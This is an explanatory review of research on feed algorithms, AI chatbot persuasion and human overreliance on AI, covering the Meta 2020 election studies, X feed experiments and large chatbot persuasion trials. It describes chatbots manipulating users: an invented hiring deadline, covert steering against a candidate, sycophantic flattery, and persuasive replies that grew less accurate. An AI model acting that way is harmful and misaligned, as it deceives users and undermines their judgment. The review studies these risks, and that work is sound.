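# Social-media influence, AI persuasion and human deference to AI systems

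## The concern and the concepts it rests on

Social-media platforms and AI chatbots both affect what people believe and do, and psychologists, political scientists, computer scientists and philosophers are trying to work out by how much. A platform such as YouTube or Facebook influences users mainly through its feed algorithm, the software that selects and orders the posts each user sees. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary text or speech using a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Many people fear that chatbots will add to the influence that feeds already have on the public, and that people will trust or obey chatbots without checking their output.

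### From feeds to chatbots

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, set out an early version of the argument when GPT-4 was new. They counted recommender systems, which include feed algorithms, among the systems that already persuade people. Companies tune these systems to increase measures such as clicks or time spent on the service, and critics had faulted YouTube and Facebook for leading users toward increasingly extreme content because it held their attention. Burtell and Woodside also suggested that a system rewarded for predicting users' clicks might do better by making users more predictable. Their only evidence was a simulation by a group at Berkeley, and they acknowledged that nobody knew whether this happens in practice.

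Most of their other examples were programs that converse. One case, which they imagined, is a chatbot that plays a romantic partner. After a televised debate its user sends it a message, it asks what the user thought, and the chat drifts toward doubts about one of the candidates, in words fitted to that one person. No celebrity endorsement can do this, because no company can film a separate advertisement for every viewer. In outline, the argument runs:

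1. Feed algorithms already shape what people believe.
2. Chatbots can move beliefs further, because they converse and adapt to each reply.
3. People consult chatbots as advisers, so the influence comes by invitation and bears on decisions that matter to them.
4. Advice that is usually good gives people little reason to check it, and the chatbot becomes an authority.

Burtell and Woodside argued that AI persuasion could lead to a loss of human control. If machines hold most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs could follow those of the few who run the machines, or whatever the machines' incentives favour. The two authors were less sure that machines would gain this much persuasive power. An AI system can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, without tiring. But it has no body, so it can't have tasted the food at a restaurant it recommends, and people often distrust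 new technology.

The third step has the clearest support. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people converse with general-purpose chatbots each week. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sorted about 639,000 conversations with its chatbot, each from a different user. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, and about a quarter of those questions were about work. The transcripts could not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

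Some of the four claims could be true even if others are false. A feed arranges what other people have written, whereas a chatbot composes its own text, so a finding that feeds have weak effects would tell us little about chatbots. The fourth claim could also be true without the second, because people can follow an adviser they trust without being persuaded by an argument.

### One decision, seven terms

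Writers on this subject use its terms loosely, so an example helps to distinguish them. A woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, by fair or unfair means | The reply points out that her savings would last eight months, and she warms to the idea of leaving |
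| Manipulation | Influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment | The chatbot's operator takes a fee from recruiters, and the reply invents a hiring deadline to hurry her |
| Deference | Adopting another's answer or decision because of who or what gave it, in place of one's own judgment | She resigns because the chatbot recommended it, without weighing the reasons |
| Reliance | Acting on an answer, right or wrong | She plans her last day around the notice period given in the reply |
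| Overreliance | Following AI advice when it is wrong, or handing over decisions that the system is not fit to make | The notice period was wrong, or she let the chatbot decide on the strength of ten lines about her life |
| Dependence | A lasting pattern in which a person finds it hard to decide, cope or work without an AI system | A year later she cannot answer a colleague's invitation without asking the chatbot first |
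| Epistemic autonomy | The ability to govern one's own beliefs, including deciding well whom to trust | She looks up the notice period in her contract, asks a friend in the trade about openings, and makes up her own mind |

The distinction between persuasion and manipulation causes the most trouble. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion, the other kind, offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they hold up to the person's scrutiny. They count deception as a special case of manipulation, but separate out coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging, which changes how the options are laid out. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*,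 instead treat persuasion and manipulation as opposites, defining persuasion as open guidance and manipulation as covert influence with a hidden aim. So a headline that AI "persuades" people can mean different things. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Definitions of manipulation can differ on whether it includes sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In one of Anthropic's examples, a chatbot tells a user that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Nobody set out to deceive the user, and there may be no hidden aim, but the reply appeals to her wish to hear yes and relies little on her judgment. It is not manipulation under a definition that requires deliberate subversion, but it might be under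 one that considers only how the influence works. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish the wrong done by the process of influence from any harm caused by its outcome. In the job case, the invented hiring deadline wrongs the woman even if she ends up in a better job, because the process disregarded her right to think the matter through.

Reliance is something a person does, while trust is an attitude. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, insist on this distinction because people may act on an answer they half doubt to save time. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. That definition suits experiments well, but it presupposes a right answer. The question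 about the notice period has one, but the question of whether to leave the job may not. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that overreliance when using AI for such life choices is harder to detect and could matter more. They also distinguish a single lapse from a settled habit of reliance. Either can occur without the other, since someone can accept one bad answer and never use a chatbot again, or rely on one daily and seldom be misled.

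Most people have good reason to defer to doctors and pilots, so Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, reject the idea that an autonomous thinker must work everything out alone. On their account, autonomy comes in degrees and includes figuring things out oneself, using one's own competences, and trusting others with good reason. A nine-year-old who writes with Grammarly has little autonomy over the result, while a professional editor who uses it keeps a great deal. The paper also warns of "autonomy self-deception", in which people go on believing in their own competence while they grow dependent on the tool.

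### Are people easily led?

How much the argument should worry anyone turns partly on how people ordinarily treat what others tell them. There are two standing views.

One view is that people believe by default. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought God had disposed humans to speak the truth and to accept what they hear. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues offered experimental support for this view. They told participants they would learn words of Hopi, a Native American language, and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When participants were distracted during a FALSE signal, they tended to remember the sentence as true, as one would expect if the mind first accepts a statement and only afterwards rejects it, with some effort.

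Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, defend the other view. They use the title phrase for the mental checks by which people judge what they hear and who is telling them. They begin with an evolutionary argument. Speakers' interests seldom match their listeners' exactly, so listeners who believed everything would often lose by listening, and communication on the human scale could hardly have lasted. Against Gilbert, they observe that it made no difference to participants if a Monishna was not a star, so they had no reason to spend effort on the question. When other psychologists repeated the design with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also argue that if people examined a claim only when circumstances called for it, they would need some way of noticing those circumstances,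 and that noticing is already vigilance. They compare it to walking through a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because each pays some attention to the others.

Hugo Mercier, one of the paper's co-authors, later gathered evidence that attempts at mass persuasion typically fail.

If people are credulous, a fluent and often-repeated message should shift the views of most people it reaches, whatever they believed before and whoever sent it. If they are vigilant, a message that contradicts a firm belief or comes from a distrusted source should have little effect, and people should change their views mainly when they hold no strong opinion or receive good reasons. A large effect of AI persuasion is compatible with both views, because vigilant people should also be persuaded by accurate and relevant facts. Experiments can help distinguish the two by comparing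 true messages with false ones, or right advice with wrong, and recording whether people respond differently.

Some writers accept the theory of vigilance but doubt that it protects anyone from chatbots. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that Mercier is right about human speakers because a confident person risks their reputation if they are wrong, which makes their confidence informative. Chatbots trained toward what users prefer have the same confident manner without that risk. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, calls fluency, helpfulness and the lack of a visible motive "honest non-signals". The chatbot really has these properties, but a person needs years of study to become fluent on a hard subject, while a language model can produce fluent text on it with almost no effort. That leaves readers to check the content,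 and Kubsch points out that this check is only as good as their knowledge. A reader with a misconception will accept a false claim that agrees with it and doubt a true one that contradicts it.

This amounts to a third expectation, that people stay stubborn on subjects they know and are easily led on subjects they don't. This is plausible but still mostly theory. Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet measured vigilance as a disposition in the situation that matters most, when the AI is confidently wrong. Maynard presents a hypothesis and concedes that vigilance is partly learned; people grew wary of advertising over the twentieth century and may grow wary of chatbots faster. One could also object that a company stands behind every chatbot and loses customers if its answers are bad, but that loss depends on the product's overall record and hardly at all on any one reply.

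### How to read the numbers

Much of the evidence comes from randomised experiments. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,198 people to four groups. One watched a video unrelated to immigration, one watched a human advocate argue for a pro-immigration policy, and two chatted with a chatbot arguing for the same policy, which identified itself as a human in one group and as an AI in the other. Because assignment was random, the groups should differ in age, party or temperament only by luck, so any gap in their later opinions too large to be luck must come from what they saw. A survey might find that heavy chatbot users are more trusting, but it cannot show whether using chatbots made them trusting or being trusting led them to use chatbots.

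The group that watched the unrelated video is the control group, and every effect is measured against a group like it. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, 42.3% of people shifted toward a harmful choice after talking to a manipulative chatbot, but so did 12.8% of those who talked to a neutral one, so the manipulation accounts for about 30 of the 42 percentage points. Controls also differ between studies. Hackenburg and colleagues used a chat about a non-political topic, whereas Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read cards that already leaned toward one option. The second design measures only what the chatbot adds to slanted reading material, so we should expect a smaller effect.

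Hackenburg's and Chen's teams preregistered their experiments, filing their plans publicly before they had the results. This makes it harder to run many analyses and report only the one that worked.

Studies report results in two main units, percentage points and standard deviations. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a rise in support from 40% to 44% is 4 percentage points, though it is also a rise of 10 percent. Researchers use percentage points both for the share of people who changed sides and, as in Hackenburg and colleagues, for a shift in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. A 5-point shift in average agreement might come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a long way. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers vary and allows comparison between studies that used different scales. If answers on a 100-point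 scale have an SD of 25, a 5-point shift is 0.2 SD. If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group would score higher than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Each estimate also has a margin of uncertainty, usually a 95% confidence interval. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that coaching expert debaters produced a gain of 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Because that interval includes zero, the data do not show that coaching helped.

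### Exposure

An effect measured in an experiment applies to people who met the message. Chen and colleagues borrow from the political scientist John Zaller the point that a voter must receive a message before accepting it, and they complain that almost all research on AI persuasion has measured only acceptance. Campaigns, meanwhile, spend heavily just to get voters to pay attention. As a rough rule:

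total effect ≈ share of people exposed × effect on each person exposed

Suppose a message reaches 2% of the public and changes the minds of 5 in every 100 people who read it. It then changes the minds of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of the public, or 1 person in 1,000. In a country of 50 million voters, that is 50,000 people, too few to matter in most elections but enough to decide a very close one.

The rule is only approximate because effects fade, people see some messages many times, and rival campaigns using the same tools may cancel each other out. The effect on each person may also be smaller outside the laboratory, since researchers pay participants for their attention. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own experiments, and suggests that the main bottleneck in using AI to change behaviour may be getting people to engage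 at all.

The calculation looks different for feeds and advice. A platform already has its users' attention every day, so even a small effect per person could add up across a large population. The woman wondering about her job opens a chatbot unprompted, whereas a campaign has to pay to bring voters to its own. Since exposure is no obstacle in her case, the open question is how often she will follow the answer when it is wrong.

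## Experiments on social-media platforms

Experiments on social-media platforms measure how far a feed changes the people who read it. In the largest, academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US presidential election. They altered what tens of thousands of consenting users saw, then asked about their politics, and found that political attitudes barely changed. Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did change some attitudes. The teams made different changes for different groups of users, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

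### The 2020 election studies

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first, for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. They did not differ significantly from users who kept the algorithm in issue polarization (how closely people's opinions line up with their party's), affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other) or political knowledge.

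Other experiments in the project changed one feature of the feed. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) describes one in which 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. They saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their attitudes did not change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that reduced what users saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), this exposure fell by about a third and none of the eight measured attitudes changed. Extreme echo chambers were fairly uncommon even before the experiment, with about one Facebook user in five getting more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

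In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups were away for the first week, the comparison covers the remaining five.

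People who left Facebook participated less in politics, by about 0.17 standard deviations, mainly because they posted about it less and signed fewer petitions online. They also knew less about recent news. They may have become better at rejecting false stories, such as one about millions of fraudulent ballots, but the evidence was weaker. Turnout, polarization and confidence in the election hardly changed.

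Votes are a possible exception. People who left Facebook reported fewer net votes for Trump, a difference equivalent to 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Biden. The estimate fell just short of the threshold the team had set in advance, and opinions of Trump hardly moved, which makes a real effect on votes harder to believe. An effect of this size, if real, would be large enough to matter in a close election.

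The project also tested paid messages. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly selected users with other advertisements. The team detected no effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates. For most attitudes, they could rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations.

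Part of the explanation is that these advertisements mostly reached people who already agreed with them. Democrats saw mainly Democratic advertisements and Republicans mainly Republican ones, while undecided voters saw fewer than people who had made up their minds. Of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw, 46% asked for money and only 26% tried to persuade. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the 2020 campaign as it was run, but much weaker evidence about how persuasive advertisements affect undecided voters. It also doesn't show that the campaigns wasted their money, because a thousand views cost about $25 and, at the upper end of the team's uncertainty range, donations alone would have more than covered that.

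All of these results are compatible with small effects. In the deactivation experiment, leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD, with an interval from −0.062 to almost exactly zero. Allcott and colleagues did not count this as significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes they tested. They cite research showing that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978. Five weeks without Facebook may therefore have undone about a year and a half of that growth, which is small compared with the rise over four decades but more than "no effect" suggests.

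### Objections to the 2020 results

The researchers raised some of the objections themselves. Iyer lists the caveats to the chronological-feed experiment: three months may be too short, other countries may differ from the United States, and users with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds remained algorithmic. The team that studied like-minded sources gave reasons to expect small effects even from a longer test. Politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook, Facebook is one of many sources of information, and people are hard to persuade during a bitter presidential election. The last reason fits the view, which Mercier and others defend, that people are vigilant about what they hear.

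Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had changed Facebook's algorithmic feed while Guess and colleagues were using it as their control, a problem the 2020 papers had not dealt with. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed's ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi's team found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during this period. The original experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so the emergency measures may account for much of the difference.

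Guess's team had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider that insufficient because the control condition itself changed partway through. Their criticism most weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects users from misinformation. It is a weaker objection to the finding on attitudes, which Bagchi's team did not measure, although the chronological feed might have had more room to improve on a default feed that contained more misinformation. The criticism also does little to explain the deactivation and advertising results, because those experiments ended around election day, when the drop in untrustworthy news began.

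Meta's involvement was another worry. The academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication, but the company paid for the research and employed some of the authors. Iyer reports that the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence" of the researchers, but also called the studies rigorous and transparent.

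The most fruitful objection was that many users had already spent years with an algorithmic feed before the experiments began in 2020. If the feed had already changed their opinions or whom they chose to follow, a few months without it might undo very little. Testing this requires people who do not yet use the algorithm, and researchers could find some on X.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

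In 2023 X let its users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts a user followed, in chronological order. The default "For you" tab used an algorithm that reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run two experiments at once, without X's involvement. Through the polling company YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

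Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment switched some people in each group to the other feed. The study compared those who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched to algorithmic | Started algorithmic, stayed | Started algorithmic, switched to chronological |
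|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right by about 5 to 7 percentage points on these questions. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all their questions on policy and current events into one index, which reduces the risk of singling out a chance result. On that index, opinions shifted to the right by 0.12 SD, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The estimate was 0.017 SD to the right, and the published figures imply a margin of about 0.04 SD either way. That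 range rules out a leftward shift as large as the rightward one, so the evidence for an asymmetry doesn't rest only on one result being significant and the other not.

In the table, people who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up close to where its long-standing users already were. This is what we would expect if the algorithm had earlier shifted the long-standing users too, and the shift had lasted. The evidence is only suggestive, because people in this sample who chose a chronological feed also differed in other ways. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news.

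Neither switch measurably changed party identification or affective polarization. The team suggest that such loyalties are too rigid to shift in a few weeks, whereas opinions about a current investigation or war are easier to change. The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected even though the algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. The theory of vigilance predicts this pattern, but the sample was too small to test differences between the parties reliably.

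#### How the effect could last

To compare the algorithmic and chronological feeds, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each. The algorithmic feed favoured posts with many likes and comments and contained more entertainment. Posts from news organisations fell from about 27% of the chronological feed to 11% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists rose from about 21% to 27%. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common.

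The researchers then looked at which accounts people followed. Those who had switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, with no significant change for liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching it off did not lead people to drop the activists they already followed. The proposed mechanism runs as follows:

1. The algorithm shows a user posts from activists whom the user does not follow.
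2. The user likes some of them and follows their accounts.
3. If the user later returns to a chronological feed, those accounts are still in it, because that feed consists of whatever the user follows.

The team checked the last step fairly directly by comparing the chronological feeds that participants saw, or would have seen, at the end of the study. The feeds of the group that had spent seven weeks with the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of the group that had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment.

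This would explain why three months of chronological posts did so little on Facebook, since the algorithm may already have influenced whom people followed there. It can't be the whole explanation, because leaving Facebook also removes the followed accounts, and most attitudes still barely moved in the deactivation experiment. Gauthier's team point out that deactivation has sometimes had political effects, including the possible effect on votes in 2020 and a reduction in polarization in a 2018 experiment. Opinions may also outlast the posts that produced them, in which case neither changing the feed nor leaving the platform would change them much.

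The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Nearly half of the posts in the X participants' feeds were political. On Facebook, posts that linked to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw around the 2020 election, according to Iyer. The two figures are based on different definitions, since a post can be political without linking to news, but an algorithm that reorders political posts still has many more of them to reorder on X.

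#### How firm the result is

Although the headline sample is 4,965 people, the positive result comes from the 1,206 who began on the chronological feed, in groups of 626 and 580. The evidence on whom they followed comes from 556 of them. Groups of this size give imprecise estimates. For example, the interval around the 7.4-point shift in opinions of Zelensky runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points.

Choosing the chronological feed took some effort, so people who did so may care more about controlling what they see and may react differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and similar traits, and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that they could not do the same for personality. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the claim that the effect persists relies on combining results from one group, for whom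 it was switched on, with results from another, for whom it was switched off.

I still expect the basic finding to hold for X as it was in 2023, but nobody can rerun the experiment on that version of the platform. The company can change its algorithm at any time, and the direction of the effect may depend on the owner's preferences.

### Changing which political posts people see

Switching between an algorithmic and a chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed had less incivility but more political content and more untrustworthy content. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) therefore changed only the number of hostile political posts that people saw on X.

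The researchers used a browser extension, so they did not need X's permission. When a participant opened the "For you" feed, the extension sent the posts to a language model, which checked the political ones for eight features, including animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and about a tenth of the average feed did. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for the treated group. In a parallel experiment, with 529 people, it added more hostile posts. The study took place in the summer of 2024 and lasted ten days. The extension left every feed unchanged for the first three days.

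Participants rated their feelings toward supporters of the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the ratings by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5. Both intervals come close to zero, but the results are somewhat more credible because the two experiments found effects of similar size in opposite directions. In surveys inside the feed, anger also changed by about 5 points out of 100, but this effect had disappeared by the survey at the end. About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

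Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X together. They followed 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election and tested five alternative ways of ranking posts, three of which came from a competition among researchers. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another did the same but also demoted insults and outrage. A third favoured posts that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, a fourth favoured posts likely to interest supporters of both parties, and a fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

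Across the five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. Participants felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. The clearest reductions, of a little over 0.04 SD each, came from adding news and from promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones. The extra news did not make people measurably better informed. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent about 20 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and about 20 more on X.

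The result should be treated with some caution because Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. Three passed the usual 5% threshold, but ten independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 40% of the time. In the finding's favour, all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and Piccardi's team had found an effect of similar size.

The reduction of 0.027 SD after re-ranking three platforms is slightly smaller than the 2020 estimate by Allcott and colleagues of 0.031 SD for leaving Facebook. One team reported an effect and the other reported none, mainly because the estimates fell on different sides of their statistical thresholds. Comparisons with the national trend can also mislead. Stray's team equate their result with two and a half years of rising polarization, measured in thermometer degrees. Using the trend of 0.021 SD a year, it would be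 a little over one year. The two scales are not identical, but the choice between them roughly doubles the apparent effect.

### From individual users to a whole society

All of these experiments measure what happens to current users when their own feed changes and everyone else's stays the same. Suppose feeds reward angry posts and politicians respond by writing angrier ones, which newspapers then report. People with an algorithmic feed, people with a chronological feed and people with no account would then live with the same angrier politics. An experiment comparing the first two groups would find no difference, even though the algorithm had affected everybody.

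Milli and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of the 2020 studies in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In their own study, they asked Twitter users how they felt about each political side after reading individual tweets. Tweets that the platform's algorithm had selected left people with a better view of their own side and a worse view of the other than tweets in chronological order did. They say it is unclear whether such reactions last, but argue that an algorithm could also affect attitudes indirectly, by changing what people choose to post.

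It is hard to know how an effect would change in size across a whole society. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have larger effects if a platform adopted them for everyone, because writers would adapt to the new incentives and the rankings would reach phones, where most people use social media and where the browser extension could not run. Effects could also be smaller, because a platform that changed its feed might lose people to its rivals. When Guess's team made Facebook and Instagram less engaging, some users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

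These experiments also leave the effects of longer exposure unmeasured. The longest lasted six months, while many people have used algorithmic feeds for more than a decade. Stray's team think six months is enough for users to settle into a new feed, but the persistence of followed accounts on X suggests that some effects could build up over years. None of the teams isolated the influence of AI-written posts or of the chatbots that users now bring into online debates.

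Researchers studying whole societies over years usually have to compare places or periods in which people gained internet access or social media at different times. Gauthier and colleagues cite such studies that find serious harms. These comparisons can capture indirect effects that experiments on individuals miss, but they cannot easily separate the effects of the feed algorithm from those of everything else that arrived with it.

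## Experiments on how well chatbots persuade

Chatbots have moved opinions much further in experiments than changes to a feed have. Part of the difference comes from the method. Researchers pay people to hold one focused conversation and ask for their opinion straight afterwards, whereas participants in feed experiments scroll past scattered posts for weeks. Most of the chatbot studies follow the same steps:

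1. A participant rates their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100.
2. The participant exchanges text messages for several minutes with a chatbot that the researchers have told to argue for the statement.
3. The participant rates the statement again.
4. The researchers compare the second ratings with those of a control group, whose members usually chat with an AI about something neutral.

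This design works well for measuring how much a conversation changes the views of people who have agreed to have it. It doesn't measure whether people would encounter such a conversation outside a study, or what they would think after hearing from the other side.

### The 2025 studies in *Science* and *Nature*

Two large studies appeared in December 2025. One of them, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political issues. The average persuasive chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month after the conversations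 with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The *Nature* study, led by Hause Lin, tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates in real elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the team recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The conversations lasted about six minutes. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. The first figure is about four times the effect of traditional advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* attributes the larger effect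 to the pro-Trump chatbot, so the reported difference between the two may be unreliable.

In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The largest shifts came in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued for the measure (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions*). These results fit the theory of vigilance, since most Americans already had firm views of Trump and probably few had firm views on psychedelics. But the comparison is loose because the countries and campaigns differ in many other ways.

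*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect in the United States remained a month later. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that the chatbots changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate but not about their own candidate, and seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. Knowing that the AI would try to persuade them did not make participants immune, which is a bad sign for proposals that rely on labelling AI text.

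### Facts, tailoring and accuracy

Hackenburg and Tappin's team varied several features of their chatbots to find out which ones made them more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| Sending whichever draft reply a second model predicted would persuade best (open models only) | 2.3 |
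| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

Burtell and Woodside had anticipated the method in the third row. The researchers who tested it trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the predictor chose one. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The method helped leading commercial models much less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not stop a small group with some technical skill from obtaining persuasive AI.

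Personal tailoring had surprisingly little effect. The team gave the chatbot a person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and also trained models on details such as age, gender and party, but no method added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear gain from interaction, which conflicts with the *Science* result, although a gain of about three points is easy to miss without a large sample. Neither study rules out a larger effect from tailoring based on much richer data, such as years of private messages. Even an "untailored" chatbot responds to what the user types, so the comparison only measures what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation.

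Facts, or at least claims presented as facts, did much more. Instructing a chatbot to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the basic instruction: appealing to the listener's own moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, and a strategy that adds claims may also change other things. The *Nature* team tested the role of facts more directly by stopping a chatbot from using facts and evidence, and its effect fell by more than half.

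An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with professionals' ratings, rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than not. But the most persuasive settings were also the least accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue from facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot combining every advantage would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

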